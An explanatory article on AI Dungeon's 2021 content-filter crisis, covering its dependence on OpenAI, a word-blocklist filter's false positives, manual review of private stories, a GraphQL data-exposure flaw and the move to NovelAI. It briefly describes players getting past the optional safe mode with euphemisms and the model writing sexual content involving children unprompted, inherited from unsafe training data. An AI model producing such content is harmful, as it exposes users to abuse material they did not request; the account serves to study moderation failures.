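# AI Dungeon's 2021 content-filter crisis and what it taught about moderating AI products

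## How AI Dungeon came to depend on OpenAI, 2019 to early 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model, a program that generates text by predicting the next word, writes the story. Nick Walton built it in 2019 as an undergraduate at Brigham Young University in Utah. Latitude, the startup he founded with his brother Alan, took it over soon after its launch that December. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, supplied the models. In April 2021, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI found that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories involving children, and asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude turned on a filter, software that checks text and blocks or flags certain content. The filter also caught innocent stories, and Latitude planned to have people read what it flagged, including stories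 that players had never shared. Many players protested. Around the same time, one of them disclosed a security flaw that had exposed every story in the game to outsiders.

OpenAI was the provider, the company that owns and runs the model, and Latitude was the deployer, the company that builds a product on a provider's model. But when AI Dungeon launched, Walton had his own copy of the model it used and needed nobody's permission to run it. The game began to depend on OpenAI in the middle of 2020, when Latitude moved its paying players to a better model that it could only rent.

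### How the game works

The player picks a setting, such as fantasy or zombies, reads a few opening sentences and types what the character does next. Older text adventures accepted only commands that a programmer had prepared, such as "go west." AI Dungeon has no such list. AI Dungeon (2019) said in its release announcement of December 5, 2019 that anything a player could express in language could be an action. The game adds the player's line to the recent story and sends the whole text to the model, which returns a continuation. Then the player types again. The resulting story is called an adventure, and it has no set ending.

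An ordinary game records where the characters are and what they carry, and it has rules for movement and combat, but AI Dungeon had only text. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of AI Dungeon, describes the model as a black box that takes in words and produces new ones, with no part of the program tracking or simulating anything. A sword existed only while some sentence about it was still in the text that the game sent to the model. In the 2019 version, that text was limited to the previous ten prompts plus the opening context, according to the news item *Here Be Dragons*. Latitude later let players pin facts, which the game then sent along with every turn. When the company wanted to add quests in the fall of 2020, it had to train a second model to spot phrases suggesting that the player had reached a goal.

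The designer of an ordinary game can rule out an event by never programming it, but AI Dungeon had no list of possible events. To moderate the game, Latitude could change the model's training or inspect the text going in or out. The game already did some light processing of that text, none of which required judging what it meant. Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that his code cut off unfinished sentences, turned the player's input into the second person and tried to suppress repetition.

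The model behind the 2019 versions of AI Dungeon was trained in two stages. OpenAI first trained GPT-2 on general text scraped from web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and voted up, using 40 gigabytes of it for the largest version. A model that has had only this initial training is called a base model. Walton then fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a smaller set of texts to give it a particular style. He used about 30 megabytes of interactive stories scraped from ChooseYourStory.com, where readers choose among branches. The instructions published with the code, in AI Dungeon's *AIDungeon2*, describe the procedure. Walton stored each story as a tree, with every action leading to a result and every result to further actions. He then flattened the trees into one long text file in which actions and results alternate, and trained the model on that file with eight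 high-end graphics processors. The model learned the pattern of the game, in which the player acts and the narrator tells "you" what happens.

The 30 megabytes of fine-tuning text were less than a thousandth of the 40 gigabytes used to train the base model. Fine-tuning on that scale changes how a model tends to write without removing what it learned before, and players quickly noticed that AI Dungeon could handle more than dungeon adventures. They could open with an interview with Gandhi and get plausible answers, because the base model had absorbed so much of the web. According to *50 Years of Text Games*, writers at ChooseYourStory were upset to find their scraped stories in a public code repository, and later noticed that their characters' names turned up suspiciously often in the game. Nobody had screened the fine-tuning data well enough, either. Latitude later acknowledged on the AI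 Dungeon help page *OpenAI and Filters* that players had found unsafe content in it.

### From hackathon to company

Walton had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers. In that game, a human referee called the dungeon master improvises the consequences of whatever the players decide to do. At a hackathon in March 2019, Walton tried to get GPT-2 to do the same job. He had only the smallest version of the model, with 117 million parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019), he wrote the first couple of sentences and the action verbs by hand, and the model wrote everything else, including a menu of actions for the player to choose from. The results were mostly incoherent. He put the game online in April or May (accounts differ), and a couple of thousand people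 tried it.

OpenAI was holding back a bigger model, saying that people might use the full GPT-2 to write misleading news articles or automate abusive posts. It released GPT-2 in stages, smallest first, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but it also described how outside researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI published the code and the model's weights (its learned parameters), so anyone could download the model and train it further on any text.

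Walton put the large model into his game, fine-tuned it and replaced the menu with an open text box. He released the result on December 5 as AI Dungeon 2. At first people played it through Google Colab, which lets anyone run code on Google's machines for free. The computing cost Walton nothing, but each new session copied about five gigabytes of model files from one server to another, and Google charged the host 30 or 40 cents for every transfer. The university laboratory where Walton worked had agreed to pay. By his account in 50 Years of Text Games, the lab was content at $2,000 a day, nervous at $15,000 and ready to shut the game down at $30,000. The total reached $50,000 in three days, which at those rates is well over 100,000 downloads. Walton took the game offline. Within days fans had set up a way to pass the files directly between players' computers.

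That rescued the game for people with the right hardware. Playing at home required a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, and without one a single turn could take minutes. Everyone else needed somebody to run the model on servers, which required a steady income. Walton told Harris in January 2020 that he had turned the game into a startup because he saw no other way to make it good. The base version would stay free, and a premium version would fund the servers.

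The game drew 100,000 players in its first week, and Utah Business reported more than a million players and six million stories six weeks later. By August 2020, Walton was reporting over a million monthly users and 18.5 million adventures, and Latitude had raised $750,000 and hired its first employees (Publishers Weekly, 2020). In spring 2021, OpenAI's website listed more than 20,000 players a day, which sounds lower but is compatible with over a million monthly users if most people played only occasionally.

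### GPT-3 and OpenAI's terms

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI announced access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights this time, so customers could use GPT-3 only through an API, which let them send text to the model and get a reply. Latitude had early access, and in June or July (accounts differ) it began selling Dragon, a GPT-3 version of the game, for $10 a month.

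Players noticed the difference immediately. The AI researcher Janelle Shane had played as a goose in December 2019, and when she did so again in July 2020, she told Publishers Weekly that the game was now much better at keeping track of her wings and beak. One veteran player told WIRED that the improvement in storytelling was "heavenly."

The improved model left Latitude with less control. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2, it could not take the model back or impose new conditions on the people running it. With GPT-3, every turn of a Dragon adventure went through OpenAI's service, which OpenAI could cut off. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API: it would bring in revenue, the models were too large for most organizations to run, and the company could respond to misuse, which it could not do after an open release. By September 2020, the same page described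 a mandatory review before any application went live and included OpenAI's warning that it would cut off applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users."

OpenAI also wrote on the page that misuse was especially likely with open-ended applications, which it defined as ones allowing "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts." AI Dungeon fit that definition closely. Yet WIRED reported that OpenAI required most customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content. WIRED gave no reason for the exemption. OpenAI was using the game in its marketing to show what its technology could do, which may have helped. The filters would also have severely limited the game. Latitude later wrote in *OpenAI and Filters* that they did not allow sex or fantasy violence, and adventure stories are full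 of fantasy violence.

So the most open-ended kind of application ran with fewer restrictions than more constrained ones. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged that it had first thought of the underlying model, GPT-3, as an internal research artifact and had not filtered toxic text out of its training data as aggressively as it might have. It also said it had been slower to deal with misuse in areas where it had no clear policy.

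Latitude built one safeguard on OpenAI's behalf. Curious people had begun using AI Dungeon to try GPT-3 without waiting for an invitation to the API. In a series of tweets, Walton (2020) explained that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, to prevent "backdoor access" to the API. He also mentioned that Latitude had fine-tuned its version of GPT-3 on a specific dataset. The safeguard protected OpenAI's control over who could use the model but did not restrict what players wrote.

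The cost of running the model made AI Dungeon more dependent on OpenAI. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay proposing a cheaper design, points out that every turn required a full-price call to the model, and that a very active player could run up scores of dollars a month in API charges. Dragon subscribers paid ten dollars a month. The essay traces much of the game's trouble to this expense, including its dependence on the API's owner and the need to accept whatever moderation that owner demanded. Latitude could not easily switch providers. OpenAI was its exclusive provider of language models, and open-weight successors to GPT-2, which anyone could download and run, were only starting to appear by the spring of 2021. Going back to GPT-2 would have meant taking away what subscribers were paying for.

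### Sexual content before April 2021

This mattered more because the game produced sexual content, as everyone involved had reason to know. According to WIRED, some players discovered within the first weeks that the model wrote sexual scenes fluently, and they valued it for that. Others complained that such scenes appeared when they hadn't asked for them. A player might try to mount a dragon, for example, and the model would interpret "mount" sexually. Within days of the launch, Walton replied on the game's Reddit forum that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable," and that the company was working on filtering technology.

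From the early months on, players also noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenarios, and they posted publicly to flag the problem. They were complaining, at least in part, that the model produced this content when they had not asked for it. The issue had been public for about a year when OpenAI raised it in April 2021.

Latitude's main answer was a "safe mode," which dropped the AI's suggestions if they contained certain words. Players could switch it off, though Utah Business found it on by default. Some players told each other that safe mode improved the erotic writing, because the model now used more analogies and euphemisms. This is roughly what one should expect from a word list, since it removes blunt phrasings but lets through suggestions that make the same point indirectly. For a time in 2020, players also saw Latitude testing a filter that replaced the word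 "rape" with "respect" wherever it occurred. The filter left the rest of the scene unchanged, and Latitude dropped it.

The game's official Reddit and Discord communities had dedicated channels for discussing adult content. When staff learned that players had used the game to generate sexual content involving children, they banned them. Most of what players wrote was not public, because an adventure stayed unpublished unless its player shared it. The veteran player who praised GPT-3's storytelling told WIRED that it had also become noticeably more inventive with explicit themes.

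In February 2021 Latitude announced $3.3 million in new funding, as TechBuzz News' *AI Dungeon Maker Latitude Raises $3.3 Million to Create Endless Gaming* reported. The same month Walton spoke to Utah Business, whose reporter had turned safe mode off on her first try and watched a story about a princess become extremely graphic. Walton said the company had not expected this. He explained that the developer of a traditional game has to program each possibility, whereas with AI everything is possible from the start and the developer has to work out how to add constraints. Latitude was still looking for ways to do that.

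He was firmer about the players. Latitude had no intention of policing their stories, and its motto was to give users ways to avoid content they did not want rather than "trying to clamp down on things." This was a reasonable response to the complaints of December 2019, which came from people surprised by what the model wrote. But it does not help when a player wants content that the provider objects to.

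## The April 2021 filter and the players' revolt

OpenAI and Latitude agree that the sexual content involving children had to be removed, but they disagree about who raised the issue and whether OpenAI's rules already prohibited such content.

### Two accounts of the trigger

WIRED published OpenAI's account on May 7, 2021, less than two weeks after the filter went live. OpenAI said it had asked Latitude to act because a new monitoring system revealed in April that some players were typing words that led the game to generate such stories.

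About two years later, Latitude wrote on the AI Dungeon help page that it had noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and had approached OpenAI to discuss safety. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit the material, a decision Latitude agreed with. But Latitude objected to the deadline, writing that the "risk of getting shut down was real" and that it had to either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's much stricter one.

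Both versions may be accurate. Latitude could have brought up the published stories early in the year, and OpenAI could have found more in April once it began monitoring the game's traffic. Every Dragon turn passed through OpenAI's API, so the monitoring could in principle also detect unpublished adventures. But neither company said when they first talked or whether that conversation led to the monitoring. Neither gave figures for how much content OpenAI found or how many days Latitude had to respond. Each company also had a motive for its account, since OpenAI's version made it look vigilant and Latitude was apologizing to its players after replacing OpenAI as its main provider.

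Whether the rules changed is harder to settle. Utah Business reported that the content violated OpenAI's terms of service, which implies an existing rule. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) lists no revision between March 12 and August 4, 2021, which seems to count against Latitude. But the document was then titled "Use case guidelines," and OpenAI did not add a section on content until November 15. That same week, OpenAI (2021) said its policies had always prohibited uses contrary to its Charter, the company's statement of principles, though a rule that general can cover almost anything the company later objects to.

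Most likely, OpenAI had a broad rule but hadn't spelled out what it meant for fiction until then. OpenAI could call this enforcement, but to Latitude, which OpenAI had excused from its standard filters, it was a new policy. Latitude's staff had already banned players for this content before April, but now they had to look for it in everyone's adventures.

### The test and the announcement

On Monday, April 26, Latitude switched on a test version of its filter without telling anyone. Some players with sexual stories began getting an error message, "The AI doesn't know what to say." They speculated about censorship and privacy, and according to Utah Business they soon worked out that the affected stories involved minors or animals.

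Latitude explained the test the next day in a blog post titled "Update to Our Community." It acknowledged that it had caught players and community moderators off guard by giving no warning. It said the test was meant to stop people from using the game to create child sexual abuse material, which it defined to include any sexual or suggestive content involving minors. The ban also covered fantasy content and characters who appeared to be minors, whatever age the story gave them.

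Latitude promised to "continue to support other NSFW content, including consensual adult content, violence, and profanity" (NSFW, or "not safe for work," refers to explicit material). In a passage that Screen Rant (2021) quoted, the company said it was committed to its founding principle of "promoting freedom of thought and expression" and had zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors.

The post also disclosed that people would read some of what players wrote. According to ActuIA, an AI news site, an automated system detected inappropriate content, and Latitude reviewed what the system flagged in order to improve it, enforce company policy and comply with the law. On April 28, a player asked on Twitter whether the review included unshared private stories, in a post that TechSpot reproduced. Latitude answered on its Discord server that it did.

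### From a flagged word to a suspended account

The process began with software checking the text of an adventure. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first filter as a blocklist, a set of words and phrases that triggered a response wherever they appeared. Players tried to reconstruct the list from what the game refused. TV Tropes' *YMMV / AI Dungeon 2*, a fan-edited wiki page, lists numbers below 18 and mentions of children or school among the triggers. Animals were also on the list until Latitude made an exception, because the filter was breaking the game's own default openings. The wiki is an anonymous source, but its description fits the examples players gave reporters.

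When the software found a match, it could block the player's action, so that the model returned no continuation. It could also flag the story for manual review, so staff might read it. Latitude said in the Discord statement, quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, that a reviewer who found the filter had made a mistake would stop reading. If the flag looked correct, the reviewer "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use, so one flag could lead staff to stories the filter had not flagged.

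Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Vice that a Latitude developer reviewed stories only in the "very few cases" that violated the terms of service. But a reviewer has to read a flagged passage to find out whether it violates the terms, so the number of stories that staff opened depended on how many the filter flagged, including those it flagged wrongly.

The last step was a suspension or ban. In April, Latitude suggested that a person would check a story before the company punished anyone. It later admitted that the first version of the filter also banned players automatically, and that some of them had done nothing wrong. It also said that OpenAI had required the manual review, which Latitude ended in August 2021.

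### Why matching words fails on fiction

The best-known false positive (permitted text that a filter wrongly flags) was the phrase "8-year-old laptop." Latitude did not explain the flag, but the filter probably matched "8-year-old," which usually describes a child, without checking which noun it modified.

Other cases had less obvious causes. One player told Vice that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after the player used a swear word. In another of that player's stories, the filter blocked the main character, a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. A Reddit user posted a flagged line that rudely asked whether someone had found a British boy in a green jacket. In each case, the filter apparently reacted to a word for a child, or to a word that can be sexual, though nothing sexual was happening to a child.

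This method works especially poorly on fiction because permitted stories use much of the same vocabulary as prohibited ones. Characters have children, go to school, swear and mention their ages. A long adventure may contain a family dinner and, much later, a sex scene between adults. Latitude had promised to allow both, so it could not ban the words. It needed to know who was doing what to whom, and how old they were, which a list of words cannot determine. Matching also misses prohibited scenes that avoid the listed words, and euphemisms had already got past the game's optional safe mode. Vice saw screenshots of content that the filter should have blocked but didn't.

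It is unclear how often the filter went wrong. Screen Rant found that the system seemed to mostly work and that false flags appeared to be the exception, but it gave no numbers. The complaints on Reddit don't show a rate either, because people post screenshots of failures and not of normal turns. Latitude later wrote that even players who understood the policy had trouble creating stories "because of all the false positives."

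These impressions can be reconciled. Prohibited content was presumably rare, and in that case even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. The security researcher who disclosed the game's data leak counted 12 million actions in four days, or about 3 million a day, including both player and AI text (report reposted as Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible*, 2021).

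Now take a hypothetical filter, with invented error rates, working at that volume. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 permitted action in 1,000. It then produces about 3,000 false flags a day. Suppose also that 1 action in 100,000 really breaks the rule and that the filter catches every one, which makes 30 true flags. The share of flags that are correct is

30 / (3,000 + 30) ≈ 1%.

So about 99 of every 100 flagged passages would be permitted text, even though the filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of such text. If all 20 of Latitude's employees had done nothing but review flags, each would have had to read about 150 a day.

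Even a filter with one-tenth as many errors would raise 300 false flags and 30 true ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, the filter could make only one mistake in every 100,000 permitted actions.

The researcher's sample averaged about 35 actions per adventure. At the same invented rate of 1 wrong flag per 1,000 actions, the filter would interrupt roughly one innocent adventure in thirty if errors fell at random. A tester who tried the game for an afternoon might never see a false flag, while a daily player would see them regularly, so the two could form opposite opinions of the filter.

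Adopting OpenAI's filter would not have solved this. In the OpenAI forum thread *How does the content filter work?*, a staff member told a user named Giada that the filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe and was built "to err on the side of caution." That is sensible for a customer service chatbot, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm, but it works badly in an adventure game.

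### Punishing players for the model's words

In AI Dungeon the model wrote much of the text, including prohibited content that the player had not asked for, whereas people who post in an online forum have normally written or chosen what they post. Screen Rant reported that harmless scenes with child characters would turn sexual without prompting, and that some players still encountered this after the filter was introduced.

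The game fed the recent story back to the model on every turn, so the model's own sentences soon became part of the input. According to the TV Tropes page, the filter blocked players' inputs while the model kept producing explicit text, and players risked triggering the filter just by continuing the story. A commenter on the Techdirt case study described automatic bans for submitting the AI's text back to it. Careful players learned to undo or edit any output that mentioned a child, however innocently.

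These are players' reports, but Latitude confirmed the main point. Part of the cause was unsafe material in the stories it had used to fine-tune the model. The same stories supplied a few characters, such as a Count Grey, that the model kept inserting into unrelated adventures and that players had made memes about. According to TV Tropes, somebody read the stories in 2021 and found that many of these characters committed rape and mass murder in them.

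Latitude removed the unsafe texts and trained a new model, but it still generated prohibited content. Latitude discovered that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data, and it had no control over what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Latitude said that in some instances players lost their accounts "for content they didn't write."

That admission complicates OpenAI's description of players "typing words" that caused the game to generate abuse. Some players did seek the content out, as TechSpot acknowledged even though it mostly blamed the model. But a flag on a passage did not show whether the player had requested it, steered toward it or merely failed to delete it. To find out, a reviewer would have had to read even more of the player's private story and separate the player's lines from the model's.

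### The revolt

Players protested immediately. Utah Business reported that about three weeks after the announcement, AI Dungeon's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, had fallen to 2.6 and was still dropping. Part of the drop came from a campaign by players to lower the game's app store scores, so the rating is good evidence that players were angry but doesn't reliably show what the average player thought. On an unofficial AI Dungeon Discord server, the discussion became so busy that the moderators effectively shut it down for a while so they could sleep.

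Many players also announced that they had canceled their subscriptions. WIRED described these as claims and gave no count. Latitude did not publish the total, so the immediate loss of revenue is unknown.

Latitude did little to calm players. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company was refining both the filter and its content policies, and Walton promised Vice that Latitude would own its mistakes and fix them. Three weeks after the blog post, Utah Business reported that Latitude had done nothing to address the community's concerns. OpenAI may have contributed to the silence. AI Dungeon's help page *Taskup Data Incident* later said that OpenAI had to approve all of Latitude's communications at the time.

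### What the players objected to

Only some of the anger was about the ban itself. One player asked on Twitter how the filter would "actually protect any real person," since the stories were invented and nobody had harmed a child to make them. CabbieCat, a player who used the game to work through experiences of childhood sexual assault, called it "an excellent therapeutic tool" because the player could pause or edit a scene at will. CabbieCat did not believe Latitude had made the change to protect victims.

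"Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement to WIRED, adding that this was not the future for AI that anyone at OpenAI wanted. He did not explain his reasons, but the ban can be justified without treating fiction as equivalent to abuse. Unlike a word processor, the companies' own software produced most of the explicit detail, and a company can reasonably refuse to generate such material even if a customer would be free to write it alone. Some players were also seeing it against their will, and others were publishing it where anyone could find it. Screen Rant concluded that the content called for safeguards wherever it came from. Most of the critics reporters interviewed accepted that Latitude had to moderate something.

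Many players were more worried about where the restrictions would stop. On the day of the test, a Discord user called Wolfe wrote that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that it was hard to invest in a product whose rules would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time." There was some evidence for this concern. The test had already caught stories about animals, which were not on the list of banned content that Latitude published the next day. By May 7, an OpenAI spokesperson was telling WIRED that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, the broader system Latitude had tried to avoid. In an August update quoted by Techdirt, Latitude wrote that OpenAI's filters went beyond Latitude's own content policies. Latitude had promised to keep allowing other adult content, but keeping that promise depended on OpenAI, which had not promised the same.

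Players objected separately to manual review, including many who supported the ban. Mimi, a player who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told WIRED that the community felt "betrayed" that Latitude would read private fiction. She and others did not object to policing stories that players chose to publish. CabbieCat compared the change to "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along." A man who used the game to explore sexual fantasies that his wife did not share told Vice that the algorithm's guess about "unconnected words on the screen" was a poor excuse for invading his privacy even once.

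Altman's statement did not answer this complaint. Latitude could have stopped the model from continuing a prohibited scene without showing the scene to anyone. Manual review did things that blocking alone could not, such as correcting the filter's mistakes and identifying people who kept trying to get around it. But the more mistakes the filter made, the more innocent stories staff had to open to correct them, and most of the people whose privacy suffered had followed the rules.

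The security researcher made a similar criticism in the report on the data leak. The researcher admitted the complaint was ironic coming from someone who had just downloaded several hundred thousand adventures to prove the game was insecure, but claimed to have shown more respect for players' data than Latitude had.

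## Exposed stories and the move to NovelAI, April to summer 2021

The security researcher, who used the name AetherDevSecOps, found the flaw on April 18, eight days before Latitude began testing its filter. The researcher was an engineer who kept online services running and had helped write AI Dungeon's Discord bot. AetherDevSecOps told Latitude about it on April 19, waited for a fix and published a full report on April 28. Players, who had just learned that Latitude's staff might read their unpublished adventures, found out from the report that outsiders could have read them too.

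### The voting flaw

AI Dungeon let players vote for stories they liked. When a player voted, their browser sent the adventure's number to Latitude's server, which sent back some information about the adventure. The reply only needed to contain details such as the vote count, but the game's API used GraphQL, a query language that lets the sender specify which information to return. AetherDevSecOps found that a vote could also request the adventure's title, its author's username and its full text, and that the server would send them even if the adventure was unpublished.

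An attacker still needed the adventures' numbers, but Latitude had assigned them in sequence. If adventure 20 existed, adventure 21 probably did too, so a short program could start at 1 and count up. In the report, which Symmetrical Data Security reposted, the researcher considered the sequential numbers by far the biggest of four weaknesses. Latitude also set no reasonable limit on how quickly one user could send votes, had no alarm for unusual traffic, and used a setting that let anyone get a list of the API's functions. The functions for saving and commenting on stories had much the same flaw as the voting function.

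AetherDevSecOps sent about 424,000 requests at roughly 1,000 a minute, which would have taken about seven hours. The researcher estimated that the game held about 50 million adventures, going back to December 2019. At the same speed, one computer could have fetched them all in about five weeks, and ten computers in three and a half days. The report proposed a limit of 500 votes an hour. A single user would then have needed more than eleven years, though an attacker could still have spread the requests over many accounts.

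This was the second time AetherDevSecOps had found "this exact vulnerability," which Latitude had fixed after the earlier report but which had come back. The researcher decided that telling only the company had been a mistake and described the public report as "leverage" to make Latitude take security seriously. Latitude switched off the half-dozen or so vulnerable functions, so for a while players could not vote, comment or send feedback. It also told the researcher that it would do more automated testing and schedule tests in which specialists try to break in.

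On AI Dungeon's help page *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude likewise says that it learned of the flaw in April and fixed it promptly. It says that, to its knowledge, only the researcher used the flaw to get data. That may be true, but Latitude did not explain how it checked, and the game had no alarm that would have detected an earlier intrusion as it happened. Latitude also does not mention that the researcher had reported the same flaw before.

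Latitude says the researcher had access from April 15 to April 19, but the researcher describes downloading the stories over a few hours on April 18 and 19. Latitude probably confused the dates of access with the dates of the stories, since players created the downloaded stories from April 15 to 19.

Latitude fairly admits that it "took too long to disclose the incident," but its claim that this delay led the researcher to publish the details is doubtful. AetherDevSecOps went public only nine days after contacting Latitude and gave a different reason, that the flaw had returned.

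Latitude did not notify its users until nearly six months after the incident, Gizmodo (2021) reported. By then, anyone who followed the game had known for months. The company said it had needed the time to work out, with outside specialists, what data the researcher had obtained and whose it was. The data included published and unpublished text, usernames, titles, tags, dates and invitation codes for multiplayer games, but no passwords or email addresses. Because many people use the same username on several sites, a username can still be enough to connect a private story to a real person.

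### How many stories were explicit

To show how sensitive the data was, AetherDevSecOps analyzed and then deleted the 343,000 adventures that players had created from April 15 through April 18. The researcher removed multiplayer games, copies of other adventures and anything beyond five adventures per player, which left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million player actions.

The researcher then searched the players' own text for words from two lists. An adventure counted as explicit if the player had used a word that occurs only in sexual contexts, and as NSFW if the player had used either such a word or a more ambiguous one. By this method, 59,100 adventures (31.4%) were explicit and 87,300 (46.3%), including the explicit ones, were NSFW.

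AetherDevSecOps described the percentages as lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. The analysis also left out the model's text and the opening prompts, so it missed adventures in which the player typed something bland and the model wrote the sex scene. But word lists can also inflate a count, because ambiguous words appear in innocent stories, as Latitude found with its filter. The 46.3% could therefore be too high or too low.

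The 31.4% figure is more reliable, since words with only a sexual meaning rarely turn up by accident. But adventures averaged about 21 player actions each, and one such word anywhere in an adventure was enough to count it, so a long fantasy quest with one crude joke counted the same as a story that was sexual from start to finish. The sample also covered only four days, two of them a weekend, and left out adventures that players had begun earlier and were still playing.

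The analysis did not support the researcher's claim that "almost half of the userbase" was involved with NSFW stories, because it counted adventures, not people. If ten players each started five NSFW adventures and fifty others each started one innocent adventure, half of the adventures would be NSFW, but only one player in six would have written any. Half would also be NSFW if every player started one adventure of each kind.

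The researcher searched for sexual words in general, so the analysis does not estimate how many stories contained the prohibited sexual content involving children. Latitude could have provided better figures, but it declined to tell WIRED how many adventures contained sexual content, and the magazine reported the researcher's 31% instead.

Even with these caveats, the analysis found tens of thousands of adventures with explicit language from just four days, so sexual writing was clearly a common use of the game. This finding supports the researcher's warning that stealing the data would be like hacking an adult website, with the same opportunities for blackmail. A flaw that Latitude had already fixed once left this material exposed.

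### The Taskup leak

On May 27, a month after the researcher's report, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. This incident had a different cause from the voting flaw, although Latitude says people often confuse the two. The flaw had put every story at risk, though nobody is known to have published any stories obtained through it, whereas the 4chan post made far fewer stories public.

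Latitude traced the excerpts to Taskup, a company that gives contractors small online jobs. Latitude had never hired Taskup and used no contractors for moderation, so it asked OpenAI. According to AI Dungeon, OpenAI investigated and found that a vendor that labeled data for it was using Taskup. OpenAI had sent the vendor samples of AI Dungeon stories, and a Taskup contractor who received them posted parts on 4chan.

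The contractor labeled text as part of OpenAI's effort to identify written sexual content involving children. Labeled examples like these can teach software to judge whole passages instead of single words, but someone has to read them first. The attempt to detect this content more accurately therefore gave more strangers access to players' stories.

Latitude says OpenAI shared the stories "without our knowledge or permission." It does not say when the sharing began or whether its contract required OpenAI to get permission. If OpenAI was already sharing samples when Latitude announced its manual review in April, players had heard about only some of the people reading their work, and Latitude may not have known about the others.

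The contractor also claimed to have information that would reveal one player's identity, but never published it. Latitude says the only personal information it asks players for is an email address. It believes this player may have typed real names and places into an adventure. If so, removing the username before sharing the story would not have protected the player, because the story itself contained the identifying details.

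Latitude waited to tell players about the leak, which had started with one of OpenAI's vendors, and now calls the delay a mistake. Its lawyers had advised it to say nothing until it had reported the leak in every jurisdiction covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Latitude later concluded that this had been unnecessary. It also needed OpenAI's approval for any public statement, which took longer than it would have liked.

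OpenAI appears to have made no public statement about the incident. The only account of its role comes from Latitude, which had an interest in directing blame elsewhere. Latitude reports that OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor.

### Models that OpenAI did not control

Players who wanted to leave AI Dungeon in 2020 would have had to go back to something like GPT-2. By April 2021 they had a somewhat better option, thanks to EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers who met on Discord. The group had started in July 2020 to build its own version of GPT-3 that anyone could download.

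As EleutherAI (2021) recounted in a history of its first year, the volunteers began with specialized AI processors that one of them could use through a research program. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so they assembled their own large collection of text, the Pile. They then trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The group regarded them as practice for something much larger and left them on its hard drives for months.

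EleutherAI released the GPT-Neo models on March 21, 2021, five weeks before Latitude's filter test, and was surprised by how many people wanted them. The release included a notebook of runnable code for fine-tuning the models on any text. In June the group released GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model it had trained on spare processors while waiting for the hardware its larger project needed. Neither release was a response to the trouble at AI Dungeon.

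| Model | Released or announced | Parameters | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest) | November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-3 (largest) | June 2020 | 175 billion | Only OpenAI, which sold access |
| GPT-Neo (larger) | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |

The largest GPT-3 model had about 65 times as many parameters as the larger GPT-Neo model and 29 times as many as GPT-J. GPT-Neo was much closer in size to the model AI Dungeon launched with in 2019 than to the one its subscribers were using in 2021. EleutherAI said GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, one of the smaller models OpenAI sold through its API. GPT-J was an improvement on GPT-Neo but still much weaker than the full GPT-3.

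Their small size also made these models practical to run. A parameter usually takes two bytes of memory, so GPT-J needs about 12 gigabytes just to hold its parameters, which fits on one high-end graphics card. GPT-3 would need about 350 gigabytes, so few players or new companies could have afforded to run it even if OpenAI had published the weights.

### NovelAI

A group of developers used EleutherAI's models to build NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI. The cloud company CoreWeave, which rents NovelAI its servers, says the team had a working prototype within two days of joining forces in late April. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that membership of NovelAI's Discord server grew from zero to more than 6,000 within days of Latitude's announcement. NovelAI did not yet have even an early test version for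 members to try.

The service launched in June, according to NovelAI's *Models*. Its first model, Calliope, was a version of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Its successor, Sigurd, came out on June 16 and used GPT-J, which NovelAI had fine-tuned on novels and short stories. Walton had done essentially the same thing with GPT-2 in 2019. NovelAI could start so quickly because someone else had already done the expensive initial training and released the models for free.

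Players could bring their old adventures to NovelAI. CoreWeave quotes one player who restarted a story there and found it "incredibly gratifying" to meet what felt like the same character again. For people who had spent months with a character, this removed one of the main reasons to stay with AI Dungeon.

NovelAI also attracted players with privacy. It promised to encrypt their stories, and the pseudonymous player Blip wrote in *Blip's Beginner Guide to NovelAI* that even the company could not read them. Encryption would have helped against a flaw like AI Dungeon's, because an attacker who downloaded the stored stories would have got only scrambled text. But a model on a company's servers needs readable text to continue a story, so players still had to trust NovelAI not to keep or inspect what they sent on each turn.

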